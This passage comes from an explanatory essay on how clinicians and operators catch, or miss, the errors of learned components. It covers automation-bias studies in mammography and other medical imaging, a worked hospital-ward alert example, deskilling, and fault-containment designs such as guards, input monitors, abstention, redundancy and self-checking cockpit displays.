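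Whether a confidence display helps depends even more on how the component fails. If the ward model's four missed patients had estimates of 17% to 19%, just under the alert threshold of 20%, showing the number would let a nurse watch them more closely. If their estimates were 2%, showing it would make matters worse. The hospital can check these estimates in its records before designing the display. It then has to test what nurses do with a middling figure, because they may not interpret it as the designers intend. Google PAIR's design guide covers when users consider a low-confidence prediction to be an error and whether they can move forward after a failure. For the ward, a tester could set up a scenario in which a patient's row shows "18%, few recent readings", and time how long it takes before anyone measures the patient's blood pressure.

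## How far users catch the component's errors

When the ward model misses a deteriorating patient, a nurse may still notice that the patient looks ill. Hospitals and manufacturers rely on this when they argue that a fallible component is acceptable because a person makes the final decision. In its simplest form, the argument is that the model misses 20% of deteriorating patients and nurses working without a display miss 30%, so together they should miss only 6% (20% × 30%).

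This calculation assumes that the patients the model misses are no harder for nurses to catch than the others, that nurses check everyone as carefully as they did before they had the display, and that they act on every alert. Each assumption can be wrong.

### A joint model of the user and the component

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) studies the problem in breast cancer screening. A computer-aided detection (CAD) tool marks suspicious regions on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a clinician called a reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The paper considers only women with cancer, so every failure in its model is a missed cancer.

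They started with something close to the multiplication above, in which the reader and the tool search the image separately. They found this unsuitable because readers may not search and judge in separate steps, and the tool's marks may influence both. Their second model allows the tool to affect the reader in any way:

P(system fails) = Σ p(x) × [m(x) × h₁(x) + (1 − m(x)) × h₀(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability of meeting case x, and m(x) is the probability that the tool fails on it. The reader's probability of failing is h₁(x) when the tool has failed and h₀(x) when it has succeeded. Nobody can estimate these probabilities for an individual woman, so x stands for a class of similar cases.

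Strigini and colleagues give an invented example with two classes:

| | Share of cases in use | Tool fails (m) | Reader fails if tool failed (h₁) | Reader fails if tool succeeded (h₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

Readers using the tool miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the tool ten times less likely to fail on easy cases would reduce this only to 18.7%, because readers do nearly as well on those cases without its help. The same improvement on difficult cases would reduce it to 17.1%, although they make up only a tenth of the total. Even with a perfect tool, readers would still miss 16.6% of cancers unless their behaviour also changed.

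The difference h₁(x) − h₀(x), which Strigini and colleagues call t(x), measures how closely the reader's success follows the tool's. With it, the formula becomes:

P(system fails) = mean of h₀ + (mean of m × mean of t) + covariance of m and t

The covariance is positive when the tool fails most often on the cases where its failure affects the reader most. In the example, the three terms are 16.6%, 0.9% and 1.4%. An analyst who knew only the averages would leave out the last term, the covariance, and predict 17.5%. Difficult cases dominate the covariance because the tool often fails on them, and when it does, readers rarely succeed alone.

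The value of t(x) can be large even if the tool does not influence the reader. If a class mixed easy cases, which the reader and the tool both got right, with hard ones, which both got wrong, she would appear to follow the tool even if she never looked at it.

### The calculation for the ward

In the earlier example, 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients are under 80 and 4 are over 80, and the model misses 2 in each group. Suppose that nurses without a display miss 25% of the younger patients and 50% of the older ones, which gives the overall 30%. Half of the four patients the model misses are over 80, so these nurses would miss an average of 37.5% of those four. The chance that both miss a patient is then 7.5%, compared with 6% if their failures were independent, and the 1.5-point difference is the covariance between their failures.

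The table adds the effects of the display on nurses:

| Situation | Missed among flagged patients | Missed among unflagged patients | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 28% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Display, unflagged patients no harder than others | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Display, unflagged patients harder | 5% | 37.5% | 11.5% |
| Unflagged patients harder, and normal rows reassure nurses | 5% | 50% | 14% |
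| As above, and false alarms teach nurses to ignore alerts | 30% | 50% | 34% |

At 14%, the display more than halves the number of missed patients, but nurses overlook more of the unflagged patients than they would without it. Most patients are better off with the display, but the 91-year-old woman with no fever is worse off.

In the last row, the ward does worse than it did without the display. The display flags four fifths of the patients who deteriorate, so the nurses' response to alerts affects the total more than their vigilance towards unflagged patients does. When nurses miss half of the unflagged patients, the display helps only if they miss fewer than 25% of the flagged ones.

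A more sensitive model can therefore make the ward less safe. Suppose the hospital lowers the alert threshold so that the model flags 90% of deteriorating patients but raises many more false alerts, and nurses begin to miss 20% of the deteriorating patients it flags. If they still miss half of those it doesn't flag, the share of all deteriorating patients they miss rises from 14% to 23%.

### Missed cancers and the absence of a warning

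Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to be reassured when a tool gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. Mammography offers some of the best evidence about the effect of absent warnings, because researchers can show people reading mammograms cancers that a tool is known to have missed.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers 60 cases, half of them cancers. The tool had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place. The readers recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers then showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the tool's output. The table gives the share of cancers recalled:

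| What the tool did | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |

The two groups may have differed in skill, because the researchers planned the study only after the groups had formed and so could not assign readers at random. The readers with the tool also did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers, where the tool should have helped. That difference could be due to chance. Even if weaker readers account for all of it, 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers remain unexplained. The gap on unmarked cancers also remained after the researchers removed six cancers that were probably invisible on the images.

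Readers did not reliably notice that the tool was missing a larger share of cancers. It missed two thirds of them, up from about 30% in the earlier sessions that all 20 readers had attended. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual proportion, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Some readers may have stopped searching too soon when they saw no marks. Others may have noticed an ambiguous spot and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this can be rational when the tool also marks most healthy women's images, because an unmarked image is then quite informative. A normal row on the ward is informative too, since only about one in 220 belongs to a deteriorating patient. A nurse who relies on it is usually right, so telling her to be more careful may achieve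 little.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that with AI they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

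Readers were unexpectedly more accurate with AI on the 14 healthy women whom it wrongly marked. They were right 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. The low suspicion scores on some marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal image on which the AI placed three marks scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on that image without AI, but only two did with AI.

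Another possible explanation is that readers became less willing to recall any woman in the second round, which always came after the first. This would lower sensitivity and raise the share of healthy women judged correctly, as happened here. Knowing how recall changed for cancers that the AI marked correctly would help to separate this general reluctance from the effect of the AI leaving a cancer unmarked. Still, a fall of 32 points is large, and it is consistent with Alberdi's result and with the missed cancers in Bernstein's chest radiograph experiment.

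### Computer-aided and computer-hindered readers

These experiments included many more tool failures than readers meet in practice, so they show what happens when a tool is wrong but not whether it helps overall. An earlier British trial tested whether the tool used in Alberdi's experiment helped overall. Fifty readers examined 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, both with and without the tool. On average, it made no significant difference.

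In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data and found that the gains and losses from using the tool largely cancelled out. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the tool, and measured each reader's ability to tell cancers from healthy cases. They then used regression to estimate how the tool changed the chance of a correct recall for each combination of reader and case.

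With the tool, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of about 32 correct decisions out of 1,980. The six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers when they used it, a loss of about 13 correct decisions out of 90.

The tool was weak on the same cancers as the readers:

| Cancers found | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
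|---|---|---|
| Less discriminating readers, without the tool | 90% | 29% |
| Most discriminating readers, without the tool | 92% | 40% |
| Tool alone | 82% | 27% |

So the tool was least able to help where help would have been most valuable. This is the positive covariance described as a risk in the joint model.

The loss among the best readers is a tentative finding. Povyakalo and colleagues call their method exploratory, and they chose the boundaries between groups after looking at the results. The six readers were also classed as the best because they did well without the tool, so some of them may have been lucky in those readings. The researchers think luck had only a small effect because ability and sensitivity were only weakly related. A new trial with the groups fixed in advance would be more convincing.

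### Wrong suggestions

Many systems suggest an answer instead of marking a place to look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

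| Experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. But the drop in accuracy is the difference between results after right and wrong suggestions, so it combines the help from the right ones with the harm from the wrong ones. It does not show how much worse the radiologists did after wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not apply directly to practice because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system.

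The component's error rate strongly affects how often its users are right. If 30% of suggestions were wrong, an inexperienced radiologist who behaved as in the experiment would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly. If 5% were wrong, she would rate about 77% correctly, though she would probably trust the system more and catch an even smaller share of its errors.

Experience seems to offer more protection against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. These numbers are small and come from only a few people. Unlike a missing alarm, a false alarm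 also gives an expert something definite to inspect and reject.

Warning users about the system may not be enough for them to catch its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reviews experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest radiographs even after hearing that the system was unreliable. The same review reports that an AI assistant in pathology improved performance overall but led readers to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases.

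### Ignored alarms

Users can also learn to ignore a component that is often worth following. On the ward, only 16 of 114 alerts are true, and the other 98 send a nurse to a healthy patient. If she can't tell true alerts from false ones and ignores half of them to save time, she avoids 49 useless checks but also misses about 8 deteriorating patients, twice as many as the model fails to flag.

Her experience reinforces this tendency. She discovers within minutes that an alert was false, but may never hear that a normal row was wrong, because the patient got worse on the next shift or in another ward. After a few months she has learned that alerts are mostly false and that normal rows are almost always right. Both lessons are accurate, but they make her less likely to catch the remaining dangerous cases.

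Early mammography tools had a similar problem. An earlier evaluation that Alberdi and colleagues cite found that the tools made about two marks per case. In a screening programme where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, nearly all of those marks must be false. *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Mammogram Interpretation 'Unclear'* (FDAnews, 2007) reports a study of mammography facilities that used such tools routinely. It found no significant change in cancer detection and significantly lower overall accuracy. The study compared facilities as they were, so other differences between them may have contributed.

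Clinicians in the randomised trial of Penda Health's language-model assistant also often ignored its advice. They fully followed only about a fifth of the advice behind red alerts, although experts judged most of it sound. Measures that only made the clinicians more sceptical would probably have done more harm than good.

### Combinations that do better

On average, people perform better with a learned component than without one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

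Hedges' g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better alone, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the difference:

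| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, and people who always chose the better answer would reach those figures. In practice, people came close with the birds but lost most of the possible gain with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This seems plausible, and it makes the user's skill an important part of the safeguard.

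Confidence figures and explanations made no significant difference across the pooled experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this is partly because most participants had no chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

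In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, human-AI combinations with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments had deliberately varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues treat the result as a reason for new experiments, not as proof. On the ward, a weekly list of patients the model missed would give nurses feedback that their work normally doesn't provide. It might also correct some of their excess trust in normal rows.

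AI also helped radiologists in a mammography study described by the Radiological Society of North America. The 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They detected cancer more accurately with AI than without it and took no longer. Average sensitivity and specificity did not measurably change, so the gain may lie mostly in how strongly the radiologists suspected each case, not in their final decisions. With AI, they also spent more time on regions that contained real lesions.

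The mechanism was much the same as in the experiments with bad results. According to DOTmed, low AI scores seemed to reassure the radiologists, who moved faster through normal cases and had more time for suspicious ones. This reassurance saves effort when the AI is right but leads to missed detections when it is wrong, so the net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong and for which patients.

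Studies of language-model advice have had mixed results. Physicians who reviewed notes found that Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with the assistant, but the later randomised trial found no clear effect on treatment failure. In the earlier review of Kenyan clinic records, more than half of the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. Some of these clinicians may have planned the same treatment anyway, so the figure does not directly measure automation bias.

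The same difficulty affects *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging. It counts a response as automation bias when a resident's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This measure includes mistakes the resident would have made alone, unless researchers compare the answers with those given without advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent text makes wrong advice more persuasive.

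### Skill loss

The joint model treats the nurses' unaided miss rate as fixed, but it may rise if they stop practising. Suppose that after two years with the display they would miss 40% of deteriorating patients without it, instead of 30%. Nobody would notice while the display worked. If it failed for a week, the ward would miss a third more of these patients that week than it did before the hospital bought the display. The nurses would probably also catch fewer of the model's silent misses when the display was working.

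The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

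This result is worrying, but the study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The study compared only about three months on each side of the introduction, which seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, and searched less actively on days without it. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse.

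Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. In an editorial on the eye-tracking experiment, quoted by AuntMinnie, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in preparing residents and for research into how automation bias affects learning. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that when residents changed only their confidence in a rating after seeing the AI's output, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. This gives some reason for concern, because they may have become more or less sure without looking at the image again.

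### The dispute over human oversight

The case for human oversight rests largely on users having information that the component lacks. A nurse can see a patient's colour, hear his breathing and talk to his daughter. She will therefore not necessarily make the same errors as the model, and she can recognise situations that the model was not designed for. She can also overrule the model, and others can ask her why.

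If the hospital ward sent help automatically to every flagged patient and to nobody else, it would miss 20% of those who deteriorate. Nurses are somewhat reassured by normal rows, but they still find half of these unflagged patients, or 10% of all who deteriorate. They miss another 4% by mishandling alerts. The combined miss rate is 14%, which is lower than that of either the model or the nurses alone.

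Critics answer that institutions usually assume users will catch errors, without measuring whether they do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies require, so the requirement makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without correcting it. Law can encourage the same assumption. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though it also warns of automation bias.

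Oversight may also shift blame onto the person doing it. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator in Tempe fits this description fairly well. Uber's software gave her almost no warning, yet the official report listed her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was also looking at her phone, so she bore some responsibility. But a company that relies on a person to watch an automated car night after night should expect lapses of attention and plan for them.

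Defenders of oversight can accept most of this but reply that it applies only to nominal supervision. To supervise properly, a person needs time, independent evidence and the authority to disagree, all of which can be provided. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* recommends that radiologists read each image and record their impression before they see the AI's answer, and that they train on its common mistakes. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggests that users who feel accountable for their decisions show less automation bias. If so, users must keep some responsibility for oversight to work.

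Telling users to examine a case themselves before consulting the tool is probably not enough to make them catch its errors. Alberdi's readers were told in training to examine the films as usual before turning to the tool's output, and they still did worse on the cancers the tool missed. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, also accepts that automation bias can make readers less able to oversee AI tools.

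Removing the person is often no better. The pooled experiments in which people made a superior AI worse mostly measured average performance, while a critical system needs protection from its rare and severe errors. A person who slightly lowers average performance might still prevent the worst outcomes, but the average doesn't show whether this happens.

The critics seem right about oversight whose effect nobody has measured. If a manufacturer claims that nurses will catch half of the model's silent misses, it should have to show this by testing nurses on patients the model actually missed. If nurses later catch only a fifth, investigators would have good reason to question the claim before they blame the nurse on duty. Even if the claim is correct, nurses would only halve the number of undetected misses. That is well worth having on a ward, but it does little for a component that would need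 to fail a thousand times less often to be safe.

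## Designs that contain failures, and what they cost the user

If nurses catch only half of the ward model's silent misses, engineers need to stop more of its errors before they reach the screen. Electronics is an encouraging precedent, because designers have more than 40 years' experience of meeting strict safety limits by combining unreliable parts. *Towards using ML in critical applications*, a set of slides, lists typical fault rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per hour for electronic components, while the most demanding safety functions allow only 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹.

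Combining parts works well when their errors are easy to detect and two parts rarely fail together. Learned components tend to break both conditions, because their wrong outputs look right and models trained on the same records are often wrong about the same patients. Designers therefore have several ways to contain failures, which leave the nurse with different things to read or do:

| Design | What it detects | What it does next | What the nurse sees |
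|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with fixed rules | An output that breaks a written rule | Blocks, replaces or flags the output | An alert, or "check by hand" |
| Monitor for unfamiliar input | A patient unlike those in the training records | Withholds the estimate | "No estimate: unusual readings" |
| Abstention | An estimate that is probably unreliable | Withholds the estimate | "No estimate" |
| Diverse redundant components | Disagreement between two models | Uses the higher risk, or withholds both | An alert, or "models disagree" |
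| Self-checking display | A row that differs from what the model sent | Marks or blanks the row | "Do not use this row" |
| Fallback to a simpler mode | Loss of the model, or too many errors | Switches to fixed alarm limits | A banner naming the simpler mode |

### Guards with fixed rules

A guard is a separately built part that checks a component's output. Safety engineers often call the component the doer and the guard the checker. *SafeDSE* (2026) catalogues what different versions of this pair can detect. In the simplest version, both run on the same processor, and the checker detects implausible outputs. A checker on a separate processor can still detect them when the doer's processor fails. A checker implemented differently from the doer also avoids repeating the doer's systematic faults.

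A guard of this kind can reject only implausible outputs, such as a heart rate of 400 or a normal row for a patient with almost no blood pressure. It would miss the low estimate for the 91-year-old woman with an infection and no fever, because that estimate is plausible. To catch it, clinicians would need a rule such as "never show a normal row for a patient over 80 who has an infection and is breathing fast". If 32 normal rows in 1,000 met this rule and one of them belonged to a deteriorating patient, nurses would make 32 extra checks to find her. Those checks may well be worthwhile, but somebody has to know that the system can miss such patients before they can write the rule.

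The guard can also miss errors if it lacks access to some of the data the component uses. *Less Manual Work for Safety Engineers* (2020), which automates reasoning about safety designs, counts an erroneous output as controlled by a safety monitor only if the monitor covers all the function's input and output channels. If the ward's summary writer reads both the medication list and the doctors' notes, but its guard reads only the list, the guard can't detect that the summary left out an allergy recorded in the notes.

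Guards are still attractive because engineers can add them without changing the component. *Predictable Software* argued for output guards and input checks in conventional programs, partly because adding them is often easier than rewriting old software. The argument is stronger for a learned component because an engineer can't simply correct a line of code when the component underestimates the risk for old women without a fever.

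### Monitors for unfamiliar input

*Runtime Monitoring for AI-based Systems* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2025) discusses monitors for a neural network that finds runways during landing. It distinguishes rule-based monitors, which verify stated safety properties, from data-driven monitors, which learn to recognise erroneous or unexpected behaviour. A monitor for unfamiliar input is usually data-driven. One common type is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds inputs poorly when they are unlike its training data, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

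It matters whether a monitor examines the input or the output. Bondavalli (2024), in *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems*, reports how often different designs rejected inputs of a kind they had never met:

| What the monitor examines | Unknown inputs rejected, three tabular datasets | Unknown inputs rejected, three image datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 82% to 100% | 83% to 99% |
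| Output | 0% to 4% | 26% to 90% |
| Both | 50% to 98% | 87% to 100% |

On the tabular datasets, which are closest to the ward's vital signs, the output monitor barely detected unusual inputs. A classifier can give a confident answer for an input unlike any in its training data, so its output may not show that the input is unusual.

For familiar images the ranking reverses. On average across three image datasets, wrong answers that got past the input monitor made up 18% of all answers, compared with 5% for the output monitor. But the output monitor withheld 33% of all answers, while the input monitor withheld only 3%. The ward would probably want both kinds of monitor, because the model can go wrong on an unusual patient or on an ordinary one whose readings are ambiguous. Nurses would then have to deal with both sets of rejections.

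If the hospital moved the display to a geriatric ward, an input monitor might withhold estimates for half the beds. The nurses would find the display nearly useless, but they would at least learn that the model wasn't suitable for these patients. Without the monitor, they would see a normal-looking row for every bed.

Dario and colleagues ask how to evaluate a monitor in terms of the safety of the whole system. That is the right test, because a monitor that detects 95% of unusual inputs adds little safety if the model handles most of those inputs correctly and makes its dangerous mistakes on other inputs.

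### Abstention and the nurse's workload

Bondavalli calls a classifier that rejects its uncertain predictions a fail-controlled classifier. Its outputs divide into correct, wrong and omitted. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, set out the arithmetic. If a classifier is right with probability α and wrong with probability ε, a wrapper that omits some outputs leaves

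α_w = α − φ_c

ε_w = ε − φ_m

where φ_c is the probability of omitting a correct output and φ_m the probability of omitting a wrong one. The wrapper can never increase the share of correct outputs. It is useful when it omits many wrong outputs and few correct ones.

Suppose the ward model now abstains on 50 of its original 1,000 patient-shifts because its confidence is low. These are 2 of the 4 misses, 20 of the 98 false alerts and 28 patient-shifts that had been correctly shown as normal.

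| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate shown | 870 | 80 | 950 |
| Estimate withheld | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| Total | 898 | 102 | 1,000 |

Bondavalli proposes two measures for such a design. The share of omissions that removed a mistake is 22 out of 50, or 44%. The drop in mistakes is 22 out of 102, or about 22%. The second figure understates the benefit here because it adds misses and false alerts together. Counted separately, the outcomes are:

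| | Without abstention | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 16 |
| False alerts | 98 | 78 |
| Silent misses | 4 | 2 |
| Correct normal rows | 882 | 854 |
| "No estimate", needing a manual check | 0 | 50 |
| Calls on the nurse (alerts and manual checks) | 114 | 144 |

Silent misses fall by half, while calls on the nurse rise by about a quarter, from between eight and nine a day to about eleven. With 30 extra visits, a nurse sees two more deteriorating patients. This is a better use of visits than checking 30 normal rows at random, since each such check would find a deteriorating patient only about one time in seven.

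But the two patients benefit only if nurses do the manual checks properly. Only 2 of the 50 checks (4%) find a deteriorating patient, compared with 17% of the alerts, so nurses may come to treat "no estimate" as "normal". In the earlier calculation where normal rows reassured nurses, the ward missed 14% of deteriorating patients. Abstention and careful manual checks would reduce this to 9%. If the extra work caused nurses to miss 11% of the patients with alerts, up from 5%, the gain would disappear.

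The alerts have become slightly more reliable because 20 fewer are false. The hospital should keep this benefit by giving "no estimate" its own symbol, so that nurses don't associate the alert bell with 50 extra checks that mostly find nothing.

Withholding uncertain outputs prevents errors only if the model is uncertain about the patients it would get wrong. To find likely mistakes, Zoppi and colleagues built SPROUT, a wrapper that combines nine measures of uncertainty and uses a second trained classifier to decide whether to omit an output. They applied it to eight types of classifier. They trained the second classifier on results from 29 datasets, mostly about network attacks, sensor spoofing and hardware failures, and tested SPROUT on four other datasets.

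In one test, a classifier was wrong on 22.6% of inputs. SPROUT withheld all of these errors and almost no correct outputs, but this left the system without an answer more than a fifth of the time. In a less successful case, SPROUT withheld about 12% of a classifier's outputs, only 60% of which had been wrong. This halved the errors but lowered the share of correct outputs from 85.2% to 80.2%. Abstention can't add correct outputs, and Zoppi and colleagues acknowledge that frequent omissions are unavoidable for classifiers with many errors.

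The classifier's own confidence contributed little to SPROUT's decisions. The most informative measure was whether several simple classifiers, trained on different parts of the data, agreed, followed by whether a separate classifier agreed with the main one. These rankings are rough because the measures overlap, but they suggest that a hospital should be wary of an abstention rule that relies only on the model's own probability.

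Zoppi and colleagues also say that the surrounding system can easily handle omissions. This is often true when a spare component can take over automatically. On the ward, the surrounding system is mostly a nurse with other patients, so how easily it can handle an omission depends on the time of day and staffing levels.

### Diverse redundant components

The hospital could avoid some manual checks by buying a second model and comparing its answers with those of the first. *SafeDSE* describes a conventional two-channel version, in which a fault in either channel appears as a disagreement. The comparison detects nothing if both channels give the same wrong answer.

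Bondavalli's experiments show how often learned components fail together. One pair of image classifiers, built on different networks and each able to abstain, gave wrong answers on 5.1% and 6.5% of inputs. Both were wrong on 4% of inputs, compared with about 0.3% if their errors had been independent. These figures are averages over three datasets, so part of the overlap may arise because some datasets were harder than others. Comparing the classifiers' outputs would still reveal an error when their wrong answers differed. But on the ward a model can only flag a patient or not, so a comparison cannot reveal a patient whom both models miss.

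Different algorithms add little diversity if they learn from the same records. A second model that used other information, such as how much the patient moves in bed, would probably add more. Both models might still share a cause of failure, for example if the hospital's network delays all the readings or the same clerks labelled both sets of training records. The nurse's view of the patient is more independent than either model, which is a reason to keep it in the process.

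Designers can combine several models by taking a vote, training another model to weigh the answers, or using a recovery block, which runs a backup only when the main model abstains. A recovery block spares the user many omissions but can remove the protection they gave. In Bondavalli's tests on unknown tabular inputs, one recovery block never abstained, whereas an input monitor rejected at least 82% of the inputs. If the ward keeps trying models until one answers, it will get an answer for nearly every patient, including those no model can assess reliably.

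### Self-checking cockpit displays

Even a correct estimate can appear in the wrong row of the screen. The Toulouse researchers and Airbus have worked on this problem for cockpits that follow the display standard ARINC 661. The standard defines widgets, which are the basic elements of a screen, such as buttons and number fields, and the messages they exchange with the aircraft's applications.

Fayollas lists the ways the exchange between the pilot and the system can fail. A pilot's command can disappear, change into another command or occur when nobody gave it, and information sent to the pilot can fail in the same three ways. A blank display is usually less dangerous than a wrong one, since the pilot can see that it is blank.

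Her work aims to prevent software faults through formal models of each widget, and to tolerate the faults that remain. *Beyond Formal Methods for Critical Interactive Systems* explains that prevention isn't enough because events outside the specification can trigger unexpected behaviour even in a formally specified system. *Interactive Cockpits as Critical Applications* adds self-checking components and replication to handle physical faults and faults in the underlying software.

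A self-checking component has a command part, which does the work, and a monitoring part, which checks it. Airbus uses the same principle in its electrical flight controls. When a pilot clicks a button, the monitoring part tests an assertion, for example that the click reached the widget under the cursor. The two parts run in separate partitions, each with its own memory and share of processor time, so that a fault in one should not spread to the other. If the monitoring part finds an error, the pilot sees a message such as "DU 1 has been compromised" (DU means display unit).

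A monitor made of assertions can be much smaller than a second copy of the program because it covers only the functions that matter for safety. Fayollas tried the method on a software control panel for the autopilot and flight displays. The panel had 123 widgets, 64 of them critical, and needed about 30 assertion monitors. She left measuring how many errors the monitors detect to later work, so their number doesn't yet show how well the panel is protected.

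On the ward display, the monitoring part could check that every row shows the latest estimate for the right patient, and that the readings behind it are less than an hour old. This would catch swapped rows and the frozen estimate after a sensor comes loose. It would not help the 91-year-old woman, because the display correctly shows the low estimate that the model sent. A hospital could easily mistake the display's self-checks for evidence that the estimates are right.

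The wording of the warning also matters. Martinie and Palanque point out in *Impact of Both System Failures and Human Error on Operator Performance* that an operator who misunderstands a system failure may then make an error. A nurse who reads "This screen is compromised" can't tell whether the heart rates are still correct. If the warning is "Risk estimates stopped at 03:10, vital signs still live", she can keep using the vital signs. When only one row is affected, a warning for that row alone is better still, because otherwise she loses the estimates for the other 24 patients.

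### Similar and different backups

After the system detects an error, something has to replace the part that failed. Pilots of the Airbus A380 normally set the autopilot's heading with a knob on a physical panel. If the panel fails, they can use a backup on a cockpit screen, which they operate with a keyboard and cursor device. Because the two use very different technology, a single fault is unlikely to disable both.

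The difference also makes more work for the pilots. To change the heading with the backup, they have to open the right page and type a number instead of turning a knob. The ranges for the navigation map are printed around another knob on the physical panel, where they are always visible, but on the screen the pilot has to open a menu to see them. Pilots need training for both versions, and someone who rarely uses the backup may be slow with it when they need it in an emergency.

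Making the backup resemble the original reduces this burden on the user but can remove some of the protection. Copying the original's software also copies its faults, and even copying only its layout may reproduce a misleading label. A sensible compromise is to keep the tasks and layout similar but use a different implementation.

In *An approach for assessing the impact of dependability on usability*, Fayollas, Martinie and colleagues (2014) examine this conflict for interactive cockpits. They argue that fault-tolerance mechanisms, mainly redundancy, can complicate the crew's tasks and training, and they propose a general approach for analysing the trade-off between dependability and usability.

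The Toulouse group makes such comparisons with task models in the HAMSTERS notation. Analysts model the same job on two versions of a system, then count the user's tasks and uses of information in each. In one example, a pilot enters a new value on a cockpit screen. The model contains three cognitive tasks, two perceptive tasks, one motor task and one interaction with the system. It also has three broad tasks, each counted as three because such tasks usually divide into about three smaller ones. With eight uses of information, the total is 24. This total is mainly useful for comparison with another design's.

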